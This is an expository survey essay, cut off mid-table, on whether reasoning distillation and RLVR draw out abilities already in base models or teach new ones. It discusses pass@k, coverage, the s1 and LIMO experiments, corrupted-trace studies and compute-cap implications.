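# Does reasoning distillation draw out what a base model can already do, or teach it something new?

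## What is distilled, and what it means for an ability to be latent

In reasoning distillation, a strong language model, the teacher, writes out solutions to many problems in mathematics, code or science, and a developer trains a weaker model, the student, to reproduce them. The student often becomes much better at problems that were not in this training set, and researchers disagree about why. Some think the student had already learned to reason from the text used in its initial training, and that the teacher's solutions only make that ability appear reliably. This is called elicitation. Others think the solutions give the student an ability it did not have before, which is called transfer. Much of the disagreement depends on what "latent" means, and people in this debate use the word in at least three senses.

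### From text to a reasoning model

Every reasoning model starts as a base model, which a developer pretrains to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code. A base model continues text well but answers questions erratically. Few developers publish what went into their base models, but the Allen Institute for AI did so for Olmo 3, which makes it a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics, code and question answering, then a short stage that trains the model to handle longer documents.

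Midtraining complicates the debate because it happens before a model is called a base model. Olmo 3's 100 billion midtraining tokens deliberately include instructions and reasoning traces, which are long worked solutions with intermediate steps and checks. During this stage, the composite mathematics score of the smaller Olmo 3 model, with 7 billion parameters, rose from 23.5 to 59.8. An ability found in a base model may therefore owe more to the last two per cent of its training text than to general web text.

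Everything after this point is post-training. The developer usually begins by fine-tuning the base model (continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) to follow instructions, which produces an instruct model. The examples often include a lot of mathematics. Researchers who study reasoning often start from an instruct model but still call it "base", as Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) do with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Beyond Pass@k*. In such a comparison, anything the model learned during instruction tuning counts as something the base model could already do.

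Developers train reasoning models in two ways, and many use both. One is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains the model only on solutions it writes itself. An automatic checker compares each solution's final answer with the known one, or runs the program against tests, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. Training then adjusts the model to raise its average reward. In GRPO, a common variant, the model writes a group of solutions to each problem, and training makes those that score above the group's average more probable and the others less so. If every solution in the group fails, the problem contributes nothing to the update.

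Distillation, the other route, penalises the student at each position in the teacher's trace by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the teacher's next token. This is the pretraining objective applied to different text. A trace provides a target at every token, whereas RLVR provides one verdict per solution. Some of the trace's tokens may belong to steps the student would hardly ever have written. Some developers train on the teacher's full next-token probabilities, not just the token it chose. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the solution and the teacher scores each token.

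An invented example shows the form of a trace for the problem of counting the positive whole numbers below 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5.

> There are 33 multiples of 3 below 100 and 19 multiples of 5, so the total is 33 + 19 = 52. Wait, 15 and 30 are in both lists, so I have counted some numbers twice. The multiples of 15 below 100 are 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90. There are 6 of them, and 52 − 6 = 46. Let me check the method on a smaller case. Below 16 the numbers are 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12 and 15, seven in all, and 5 + 3 − 1 = 7. That matches, so the answer is 46.

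A textbook solution would subtract the overlap from the start. The trace also includes the mistake, the moment of noticing it, the repair and a test of the method, so a student trained to predict the trace learns to predict all of these steps. Real traces are much longer. Ettinger and colleagues let their teacher generate up to 32,000 tokens. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" are easy to count, and researchers use them as signs of reflection, but Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) warn in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* that they are a poor guide to solution quality.

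To build the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues first fine-tuned the base model on about 2.25 million examples, with traces largely from two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. After that stage alone, the model scored 73.5% on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition. Further fine-tuning on traces from another strong model, Qwen3 32B, made it worse. Qwen3 32B's traces did help when the developers paired each with a much weaker model's answer and trained the model to prefer the better of the two. That step followed by RLVR raised the score to 76.8%, and three more weeks of RLVR raised it to 80.6%. The final model is therefore a distilled model further trained with reinforcement learning. The team also ran RLVR directly on the base model, which is a cleaner test of what reinforcement learning adds by itself.

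The stages use very different amounts of compute. On a cluster of 1,024 processors, everything up to the finished 32B base model took about 47 days and the initial post-training about nine, including repeated runs. These figures exclude the compute used to train the teachers. The dispute therefore matters to anyone who wants to limit AI by capping training compute, by law or treaty, because such a cap would fall mostly on the long first stage. If post-training only elicits, the cap limits what anyone could later draw out of a model, but base models already in circulation may have abilities they don't yet show. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that actors with limited resources might bring out a latent ability with minimal data and compute, whereas an ability that has to be taught presents a higher and more predictable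 barrier. If traces transfer skill, a student well under the cap could get from a stronger teacher what its own pretraining never supplied, and a limit on pretraining alone would not prevent this.

### Accuracy, pass@k and coverage

To ask whether a base model "could already" solve a problem, one needs a measure of what it can do. Language models sample their answers, so the same prompt yields different solutions on different runs. Let p be the chance that a single sampled answer to a given problem is correct. A model's accuracy on a test is the average of p over the problems. If it makes k independent attempts at one problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is

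pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the pass@k of a whole test is again the average over its problems. At k = 1 this is just accuracy. At large k, typically 128 to 1,024, researchers treat it as the model's coverage, an estimate of the share of problems it can solve at all. In practice they draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the probability that k of the samples, picked at random, include a correct one. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses 256 samples and subtracts the base model's pass@256 from the trained model's, so that a positive difference means that training widened coverage.

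Accuracy and coverage can move in opposite directions. Kim and colleagues give an example with two models and three problems:

| | Model A, one attempt | Model A, 256 attempts | Model B, one attempt | Model B, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 0.9 | ≈ 1 | 0.5 | ≈ 1 |
| Problem 2 | 0.9 | ≈ 1 | 0.5 | ≈ 1 |
| Problem 3 | 0.003 | 0.54 | 0.5 | ≈ 1 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 1.0 |

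Model A is more accurate but has smaller coverage. The order reverses well before 256 attempts. With two attempts each, A scores 0.66 and B scores 0.75. Suppose B is a base model and A is the same model after post-training. A user who asks each question once has a better model after the training, but a researcher who measures coverage will report that the training destroyed some of the model's ability.

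The claim that a base model cannot solve a problem always means that it cannot solve it within the number of samples tried. Kim and colleagues calculate that 0 correct answers in 256 samples shows only that p, the chance that a sample is correct, is below about 0.012, with 95% confidence, since 1 − 0.05^(1/256) ≈ 0.012. Model A, whose p on the third problem is 0.003, would fail all 256 times in 46% of such experiments. Lowering the bound to 0.003 takes about a thousand samples.

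Success with an unlimited budget would not show that a model has a latent ability, however, because a language model gives every possible string of tokens, including every correct solution, some probability above zero. There is no agreed cutoff. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, concede that even random draws from the vocabulary would produce a correct solution if k were astronomically large, and they base their argument on budgets of 128 or 1,024. Kim and colleagues count a problem as within a model's range if p exceeds a small threshold, usually between 0.01 and 0.001. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at k = 32, on the ground that larger values reward repeated guessing.

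The worry about guessing is serious when there are few possible answers. Dragoi and colleagues tested their starting model on a set of probability problems with only 30 distinct answers, and its pass@k was 1 after 2^13 (about 8,000) attempts per problem. Picking one of the 30 answers at random would give a pass@128 of 0.99. Dragoi and colleagues instead propose Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves with a success rate of at least τ. At τ = 0.6, Model A in the table covers two of the three problems and Model B covers none. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, and as k grows, nearly all the weight moves to success rates close to zero. On a harder version of the probability problems, the starting model had a higher pass@k at large k than the models trained from it with RLVR, but its coverage dropped sharply when the required success rate was only 2.5%.

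Yue and colleagues partly address the problem of lucky guesses. They read the reasoning behind rare successes by hand and include programming problems, where nobody passes a full set of tests by luck. High coverage at large k is therefore decent evidence of ability for code, and for mathematics where someone has checked the working, but it is hardly evidence for short numerical answers from a small range.

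### Three senses of "latent"

In the most common sense of "latent", which is based on coverage, an ability is latent if the base model produces correct solutions within a feasible number of samples.

Another sense concerns training. An ability is latent if very little information from the training data suffices to bring it out. Donoway and colleagues make this exact with a quantity called excess description length. Before the model trains on each example, record how many bits it would need to encode the right answer, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gives to that answer. Then train on the example and go on to the next. At the end, subtract from each entry the average number of bits L which the finished model needs for a fresh example:

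EDL = Σᵢ (bits for example i before training on it − L)

The sum measures how much the model absorbed that carries over to new cases. It averages zero for random labels, however long the training, because nothing learned from them carries over. The paper's toy cases show why a small amount of data may be enough. The question "What is 2 + 2?" has several reasonable answers, including "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2", and one example can show which the user wants. If a model has 1,024 candidate rules and a single example rules out all but one, that example removes ten bits of uncertainty. By contrast, if a task consists of 100 unrelated facts, the student must see each one at least once. If the examples arrive at random, this takes about 519 of them on average, and until then the student keeps failing on the facts it hasn't seen.

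These illustrations are idealised, as Donoway and colleagues say, and the quantity depends on the training algorithm as well as on the model and data. They still show that the number of examples is the wrong measure of how much information a student receives. A thousand traces of 10,000 tokens each contain ten million tokens, which is not obviously "very little information". Some of what a student learns from the traces is also only format, such as where to put the final answer. Students pick up format quickly, and the resulting early jump in score can look like a new ability.

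In the remaining, mechanistic sense, an ability is latent if the network already contains the machinery for it. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes a concrete example, the attention pattern, which determines which earlier tokens the network draws on as it processes each new one. In small models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random starting points for each size, abilities appeared abruptly during training when a model learned the patterns that the task depends on. At least for simple tasks, then, whether the machinery exists has a definite answer.

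For larger models the evidence is more indirect. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested four models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, using simple classifiers to identify which capabilities a task requires from the models' internal activations. The classifiers were right 92 to 95% of the time. When the models were prompted with four examples to state the required capabilities in words, they were right only 54 to 69% of the time. Evidently, some information in the network does not reach the output. But classifiers that used only the wording of the task reached 83 to 86%, so much of the information was available in the wording itself. The gap was wider on deliberately deceptive tasks, where classifiers using activations reached about 60% and those using wording less than 39%. Even when an outside classifier can extract information from a model, the model may not be able to use it.

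None of the three senses guarantees the others. The random guesser with 30 values to choose from has excellent coverage but no machinery for probability. Conversely, suppose a base model can add four-digit numbers perfectly and reverse a string of digits, but the checker accepts only sums written backwards. The model writes its sums the normal way round, so a thousand samples may well contain no correct answer. The ability is absent by the test of coverage, but all the machinery is there, and one or two examples of a backwards sum might be enough to bring it out.

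A case closer to real mathematics is harder to classify. Suppose that a problem takes twelve steps and that the base model gets each right half of the time, independently of the rest. It then solves the whole problem once in 4,096 attempts on average, and its pass@256 is about 6%. If training on a teacher's traces raises the success rate at each step to 95%, the model solves the problem on the first attempt 54% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but the complete solution was practically out of its reach. Under the coverage test this is transfer, but under the machinery test it is elicitation, unless keeping twelve steps in order requires machinery that the base model lacked. These success rates don't measure how much training the change required.

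## The case for elicitation: strong reasoners from about a thousand traces

The case for elicitation rests on how few examples it takes to produce a reasoning model. If training on a few hundred worked solutions takes a student model from failing most problems in a hard competition to solving half of them, the student must have learned nearly all the necessary algebra, geometry and number theory before that training.

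The idea is older than reasoning models. *LIMA* (2023), a paper on turning base models into chat assistants, proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis: a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it only which format and style to use with people. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough for the later training. *LIMA* used 1,000 prompts, some from online question-and-answer forums and some that people wrote for the purpose, with answers that all followed the style of a helpful assistant. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that the hypothesis gives "knowledge" and "capabilities" no precise meaning. Its supporters also cite different kinds of evidence: that a model can be adapted with few examples, with few changed parameters, or with a well-chosen prompt and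 no training.

Two research groups extended the hypothesis from tone and format to reasoning, including competition problems with a dozen steps. To explain their results in *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) guess that a model meets so much reasoning in the trillions of tokens of its pretraining text that the ability is already present, and that fine-tuning "just activates it". Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into an explicit hypothesis in *LIMO*, arguing that where pretraining has given a model comprehensive knowledge of a domain, a small number of carefully designed examples can bring out sophisticated reasoning. The amount of demonstration needed, which they call the "elicitation threshold", depends, they say, on how complete the model's knowledge is and how well the examples show the model how to use it, not on how hard the task is.

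Ye and colleagues also explain why the examples should be long. A model has little room to apply its knowledge in a few lines, but with thousands of tokens it can try an approach, check it and start again. The examples serve as templates for doing this.

This hypothesis has three testable consequences. First, the same examples should do little for a student with poorer pretraining. Ye and colleagues report this result for an older Qwen model, which reached only 9.2% on AIME 2024. Second, the form of the traces should matter more than the mathematics in them. Third, once a student is over the threshold, further examples should add little, even on the hardest problems.

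### A thousand traces out of 59,029

Muennighoff and colleagues wanted the simplest way to produce a strong reasoner. They started with 59,029 questions from 16 sources. Just over half came from NuminaMATH, a collection of mathematics problems from the web. The rest included old AIME papers, science Olympiads, law-school admission tests, 182 questions from Stanford's PhD qualifying exam in statistics, and 23 brain-teasers of the kind that trading firms use in job interviews. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking wrote a trace and an answer for each question. The team removed duplicates and checked the questions for overlap with the tests they planned to use.

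They then cut the pool to 1,000 examples by three criteria. For quality, they dropped failed requests to Gemini and badly formatted questions, which left 51,581. For difficulty, they dropped every question that either Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved, which left 24,496. For diversity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted the questions into fields of mathematics and science, and the team repeatedly picked a field at random and then a question from it, favoring long traces. The final 1,000 questions cover 50 fields and include 384 from sources the team trusted enough to exempt from the later filters.

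The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, one of the two models used to filter the questions, so it had already failed at least 616 of its 1,000 training questions. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100 processors, or about seven processor-hours. Training the Olmo 3 base model of the same size took more than a million processor-hours.

After those 26 minutes, the student's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, or from 8 problems out of 30 to 15. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty, it rose from 84.0% to 92.6%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, it rose from 49.0% to 56.6%.

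Muennighoff and colleagues slightly improved the student's performance without further training. Whenever the model was about to end its reasoning, they blocked the end marker and added the word "Wait", which made it continue. In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry", then rereads the word after the added "Wait" and finds three. The technique raised the AIME score to 56.7%, a gain of two problems. The benefit levelled off after about six repetitions, and overuse could send the model into loops. Because the gain came from inserting a word rather than from training, it is as clear a case of elicitation as any, though a small one.

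Muennighoff and colleagues also varied the training set. With 1,000 questions picked at random from the pool, the student scored 36.7% on AIME. With 1,000 questions spread evenly over the fields but not filtered for difficulty, it scored 26.7%, no better than before training. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 processor-hours and gave a score of 53.3%, one problem more than with the 1,000 selected examples. The researchers conclude that selecting examples well matters a great deal and that adding more helps very little.

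An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the thousand traces to have reached the right answer. The team allowed this on purpose, because they cared more about capturing the process of reasoning than about correct solutions. A student model that learned its mathematics from these traces would have been learning from many wrong solutions, so its improvement suggests that the mathematics came from elsewhere.

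### Eight hundred problems, and gains outside mathematics

The first version of *LIMO* used 817 training problems and reported 57.1% on AIME 2024. GAIR, the laboratory that released the data, now lists that set as a legacy resource. The revised paper uses 800 problems and reports 63.3%. The other *LIMO* results here also come from the revision.

Ye and colleagues filtered their data more strictly than the *s1* team. They started with tens of millions of mathematics problems and discarded those that a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, solved within four attempts. A much stronger reasoning model then attempted each remaining problem 32 times, and they kept only the 2,125 problems that it solved one to three times. Three reasoning models wrote solutions to these problems. The team scored each solution on its length (30% of the score) and on how often it used words that suggest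 checking, such as "verify" (20%), tentative words such as "perhaps" (25%), and connectives such as "therefore" (25%). They kept the best solution to each problem and used the 800 highest-scoring problem-solution pairs as the training set. They trained the student, again Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on these pairs for 15 epochs.

The student's AIME score rose from 16.5% to 63.3%. Training the same student on 100,000 ordinary step-by-step solutions from NuminaMath instead lowered its score to 6.5%, while training it on 114,000 reasoning traces from another public collection raised it to 50.2%. Ye and colleagues also varied the size of their own set. The student scored 57.5% with 400 examples and 69.6% with 2,000, so the first 400 accounted for 41 of the 53 points gained. A student learning an ability from nothing would not usually improve so much from so few examples.

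The results outside mathematics are even harder to explain as transfer. The training set contained only mathematics problems, yet the student's score rose from 48.0% to 70.7% on GPQA and from 41.2% to 52.2% on Minerva, a set of undergraduate questions in science and engineering. Eight hundred mathematics problems cannot have taught it chemistry, so it must have known the chemistry already, and the traces must have changed how it used that knowledge.

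| | Traces | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, as Muennighoff and colleagues scored it | none | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| *s1* student | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| *s1* student with added "Wait" | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, as Ye and colleagues scored it | none | 16.5 | 79.4 | 48.0 |
| *LIMO* student | 800 | 63.3 | 95.6 | 70.7 |
| DeepSeek's own 32B student | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

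*s1* and *LIMO* both find that the student improves on science, but the size of the gain is less certain. The *s1* student gained 8 to 11 points on GPQA, even though its training set included science questions. The *LIMO* student gained 23 points and scored higher than a student that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 traces. The test has 198 questions, so chance accounts for an error of about 3 points either way. That is too small to explain the difference between the two gains, which may come from the teachers or the way each team ran the test.

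### Traces with wrong answers and scrambled digits

If traces only show a student how to use what it knows, then damaging the mathematics in them should do little harm, while damaging their structure should do a lot. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They took 4,618 correct traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, made several damaged versions of the set, and trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each. To damage the content, they swapped in traces that ended in a wrong answer, replaced digits at random (e.g. "1 + 1 = 3"), or deleted sentences with words such as "wait". To damage the structure, they split each trace into steps and then shuffled the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other problems. They left the final write-up of the solution unchanged in these structural tests.

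| Training set | Average of four mathematics tests | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.7 | 16.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 | 40.0 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 | 30.0 |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 | 30.0 |
| All digits random | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| All "wait" sentences removed | 63.0 | 33.3 |
| A third of the steps shuffled | 62.3 | 33.3 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | 23.3 |
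| All steps deleted | 49.5 | 13.3 |
| All steps from other problems | 44.5 | 10.0 |

Students trained on disordered traces wrote long responses that used the right words, but their solutions were not coherent. After training on shuffled steps, over 92% of responses opened with a phrase such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. Training on steps from other problems made a student perform worse than it had before training, even though every step came from a correct solution.

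Li and colleagues describe the effect of damaged content as minimal, which is true of the total score but less obviously true of the improvement. Correct traces added 9.6 points to the average and traces with wrong answers added 6.4, so the wrong answers removed a third of the benefit. Some of this may be chance. The student scored lower when the team removed a fifth of the "wait" sentences (62.3) than when they removed half (65.9) or all (63.0). That pattern makes no sense as an effect of the words, which suggests that differences of about three points mean little. The comparison between content and structure is also uneven. A solution with a wrong final answer may contain mostly sound steps, and the student did about as well with a third of the steps out of order as with 70% of the digits wrong. There is evidently a limit to how bad the content can be, because the student could barely answer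 anything when every digit was random.

The same experiments also support elicitation by showing how little of the network needs to change. LoRA fine-tuning leaves the original network fixed and trains a small set of added parameters, in this case fewer than 5% of the total. Earlier research had found that it works poorly on tasks that require new knowledge. For learning to write long traces, it worked about as well as training the whole network, which suggests that the student was not gaining much new knowledge.

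Li and colleagues also measured coverage, recording several students' pass@k, for k up to 128, on OlympiadBench, a collection of Olympiad questions. They then trained the students on 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1. After training, each student's accuracy roughly matched its earlier pass@k for some k between 2 and 16. Students with low pass@k before training gained little. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, had solved fewer than 10% of the problems in eight attempts, and the traces hardly improved it. This is close to what we would expect if the students' abilities were latent in the coverage sense. But the comparison uses averages, so it does not show that the problems a student solved after training were the same ones it could sometimes solve before. Weak students may also have gained little because they learn slowly, which would fit either view.

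### Which training put the ability there?

Muennighoff and colleagues attribute the ability they activated to pretraining, but their student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, was not a base model. Its developer had already instruction-tuned it. *LIMO* and the damaged-trace experiments used the same model. These results show that the ability to reason was largely in place before the last thousand examples, but not whether it came from web text or from worked mathematics in the training stages just before those examples.

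Evidence from students without instruction tuning is more limited. Li and colleagues trained eight students on their 17,000 traces, including the base versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. Seven of the eight clearly improved, so at least one of those two base models must have improved. But 17,000 traces is far more than 1,000, and a base model may already have been trained on reasoning traces during midtraining, as Olmo 3 was.

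The choice of model family may also make the case for elicitation look stronger than it is. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* that Qwen models check their work, backtrack, set intermediate goals and work backwards from the answer before anyone trains them on traces, and that Llama models lack these habits. A Qwen student therefore has much of the template before distillation begins. In Li and colleagues' comparison, Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma2-27B both gained less than the Qwen2.5-32B student. The figure of about a thousand traces comes from Qwen2.5, and other families may need more.

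The *LIMO* examples also took more work to produce than their small number suggests. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 traces, selected the problems and wrote some of the solutions. The 800 examples are therefore a refined product of large-scale distillation. This does not count against elicitation in principle, since examples that draw out an existing ability may still take a lot of work to make.

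### Scores on thirty problems

Most of these claims rely on AIME 2024, where each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on this test 20 times each, changing only the random seed. Scores varied by 5 to 15 points. They call this a standard deviation, but the average of 30 independent answers cannot have a standard deviation above about 9 points, so the higher figure probably describes the range of scores across runs. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing the hardware moved them by up to 8. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. The main *s1* scores come from one run in which the model always picked its most probable next token, and the *LIMO* scores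 on AIME average four samples per problem.

The papers report different AIME scores for the same models. *s1* reports 26.7% for the starting model, *LIMO* reports 16.5%, and Li and colleagues report 16.7%. The *s1* student's gain would be about 33 points instead of 23 if measured from the lower scores. The disagreement over QwQ-32B-Preview is larger. It scores 50.0% in *s1* and *LIMO* but only 33.3% in Li and colleagues' tables, which makes one of their students look better than its teacher. Two scores can be safely compared only if they come from the same paper, and even then a difference of one or two problems isn't meaningful.

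The central finding still holds. A 47-point gain on AIME far exceeds the noise, and so does the *s1* student's gain of 43 problems out of 500 on MATH500. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models under uniform conditions, the gains from fine-tuning on traces held up better than those from other methods, including on newer tests.

The evidence is weaker for finer claims about how many traces are needed and which ones. Muennighoff and colleagues give a 95% interval for the difference between their chosen thousand and the full 59,000 that runs from 13 points in favour of the small set to 20 points in favour of the large one, so quantity could matter a great deal or hardly at all. Their chosen thousand beat a random thousand by four problems. Sun and colleagues found a difference of only about one point between a specially constructed set and a random one, provided the traces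 were long and came from DeepSeek-R1.

Ye and colleagues trained students on five sets of solutions to the same 500 problems, and the sets that their scoring rule rated higher produced better students. But 70% of the rule's score comes from counting particular words, and Li and colleagues found that removing all the "wait" sentences did little damage. Length, the remaining 30%, may account for most of the rule's predictive success. That would support the elicitation view in one way, because a random set of long traces carries less deliberate instruction than a carefully chosen one. It would also count against the part of the *LIMO* hypothesis that requires precisely designed demonstrations.

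### Problems that a thousand traces leave unsolved

Average scores also don't show which problems a student has learned to solve. Sun and colleagues sorted the AIME 2024 problems into four tiers (easy, medium, hard and extremely hard) by how well various models did on each, with eight attempts per problem. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved easy problems more than half the time and medium ones about 10% of the time. After fine-tuning on about 1,000 traces, students solved medium problems about 90% of the time.

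This is the jump that the elicitation view predicts. Sun and colleagues found that 500 or more long traces from DeepSeek-R1 were enough to produce it, whether the traces dealt with algebra, calculus, geometry or logic puzzles. A student trained only on calculus can hardly have learned geometry from it. Part of the jump comes from how the problems were sorted into tiers, because the models used to sort them included the *s1* and *LIMO* students. A problem that these students solved and the untrained model did not would naturally land in the medium tier. Sorting does not explain the whole jump, however, since new students that Sun and colleagues trained also reached 90%.

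The untrained model failed all eight attempts on half of the medium problems. Eight failures on a problem imply, with 95% confidence, only that the model's chance of success per attempt is below about 0.31, so it could have been able to solve those problems within a few more attempts.

The results depended on which model wrote the traces. When Sun and colleagues trained a student on the same 1,000 questions from *s1*, it reached the 90% mark with DeepSeek-R1's solutions but not with Gemini's. Short traces did not get it there either. If traces only signal the student to start reasoning, it is odd that one strong reasoner's traces should work so much better than another's. A defender of elicitation can reply that R1's traces demonstrate checking and backtracking more fully, but would then be conceding that the student takes something specific from the demonstration.

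Results on the hard tier contradict the *LIMO* hypothesis that the amount of training needed does not depend on how hard the task is. Students trained on about 1,000 traces solved only 25% of these problems. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of traces, so each further gain required many times more data, and it levelled off near 65% in a comparison that included students trained on 114,000 and about a million traces.

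To see what was going wrong, Sun and colleagues split two hard problems into steps and tested each step separately. One problem was to find a length in a figure made from a triangle, its circumscribed circle and two tangents. The *LIMO* student got each of the first three steps right at least 87.5% of the time but the last only 25% of the time. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, got the last step right 87.5% of the time. The other problem was to find the volume of a tetrahedron, which involves a long calculation. The *LIMO* student failed at this in all eight attempts, a later version of the *s1* student succeeded in two, and QwQ-32B succeeded in all eight. Eight attempts are too few to tell whether a student that fails in this way has the skill but uses it unreliably, or doesn't have it yet.

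With several attempts at each problem, students trained on small sets could solve as many AIME problems as DeepSeek-R1. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that such students have the potential of a much stronger model and lack only its stability. The result is good evidence that a thousand traces are enough to give a Qwen student wide coverage. It is weaker evidence of what the student could do before fine-tuning, because it measures the fine-tuned model's coverage.

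None of the models Sun and colleagues tested did well on the extremely hard problems, which call for an unusual idea or strong geometric intuition. On the hard tier, two models scored above 65%, QwQ-32B and STILL-3, the latter of which can run Python code as it works. QwQ-32B's developer has not disclosed how much data was used to train it, so Sun and colleagues could not tell whether reinforcement learning has an advantage of its own or QwQ-32B was trained on more data.

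## The case that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens the base model

Many of the traces described so far came from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which got much of their reasoning ability from large-scale RLVR. What a student can learn from these traces therefore depends partly on how RLVR changed the teachers. The traces may contain something that no base model had if RLVR taught the teachers new ways to reason. But if RLVR only made them produce their base models' best solutions more often, which researchers call sharpening, each trace is something the teacher's base model could already generate.

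Even if reinforcement learning only sharpens the teacher's base model, distillation could still teach the student something new. Teachers usually start from larger base models, so their traces may include steps that the teacher's base model could take but the student's could not. Anything new to the student would have come from the teacher's pretraining rather than its reinforcement learning.

### Base models catch up when they get enough attempts

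The main evidence for sharpening comes from Yue and colleagues, who compared models before and after RLVR with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For mathematics, they mostly used models that another group had trained with GRPO from Llama-3.1-8B and the 7B, 14B and 32B base versions of Qwen2.5. That group trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, the source of MATH500, and rewarded only correct answers. Yue and colleagues added two RLVR models with strong AIME scores, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. They also tested programming models and a model that answers geometry questions about images. The programming models had started from instruct or distilled models, so those comparisons show what RLVR adds after fine-tuning.

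Each base model and its RLVR-trained version received the same prompt, with no worked examples that might help the base model, and could write up to 16,384 tokens. The trained versions scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the trained version led by nearly 30 points with one attempt, and the base model still overtook it with more attempts.

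The same pattern appears in which problems each model solved. The Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. Its RLVR version solved 19, all among those 23. On about 50 recent programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

Some of these successes could be lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that a model answered correctly less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The base model's rare successes were no less sound than the trained model's, though the AIME samples are tiny.

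Their standard for a sound solution may also have been generous. One of the two base-model solutions they print as examples is for a problem about 900 residents who own various items. The model gets a negative number of people, rejects this as impossible, and tries twice more. Its final formula is right, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and then gets 805 instead of 905 for the amount to subtract. The two errors cancel, so the model had the right method but reached the correct answer, 73, by luck.

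Yue and colleagues then asked whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. They had both models write 16 solutions to each of two AIME problems and computed each solution's perplexity under the base model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log P(token t | problem and earlier tokens))

where T is the number of tokens. Perplexity is low when the base model gives the text a high probability. The RLVR solutions fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own solutions, so they looked like text that it was likely to write.

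This conclusion rests on only two problems, and perplexity can also be low when the base model would rarely take a decisive step. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one token to which the base model gives a probability of 0.001. That token raises the perplexity by only about 0.7%, because the formula averages over all 1,000 tokens, but the base model would take that step only once in a thousand attempts.

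### What longer training did to coverage

To compare training methods directly, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 Olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH and kept 821 others for testing. The results for GRPO at different stages of training were as follows.

| Training steps | Accuracy on training problems | Accuracy on unseen problems | pass@256 on unseen problems | pass@256 on MATH500 |
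|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 95.4 |

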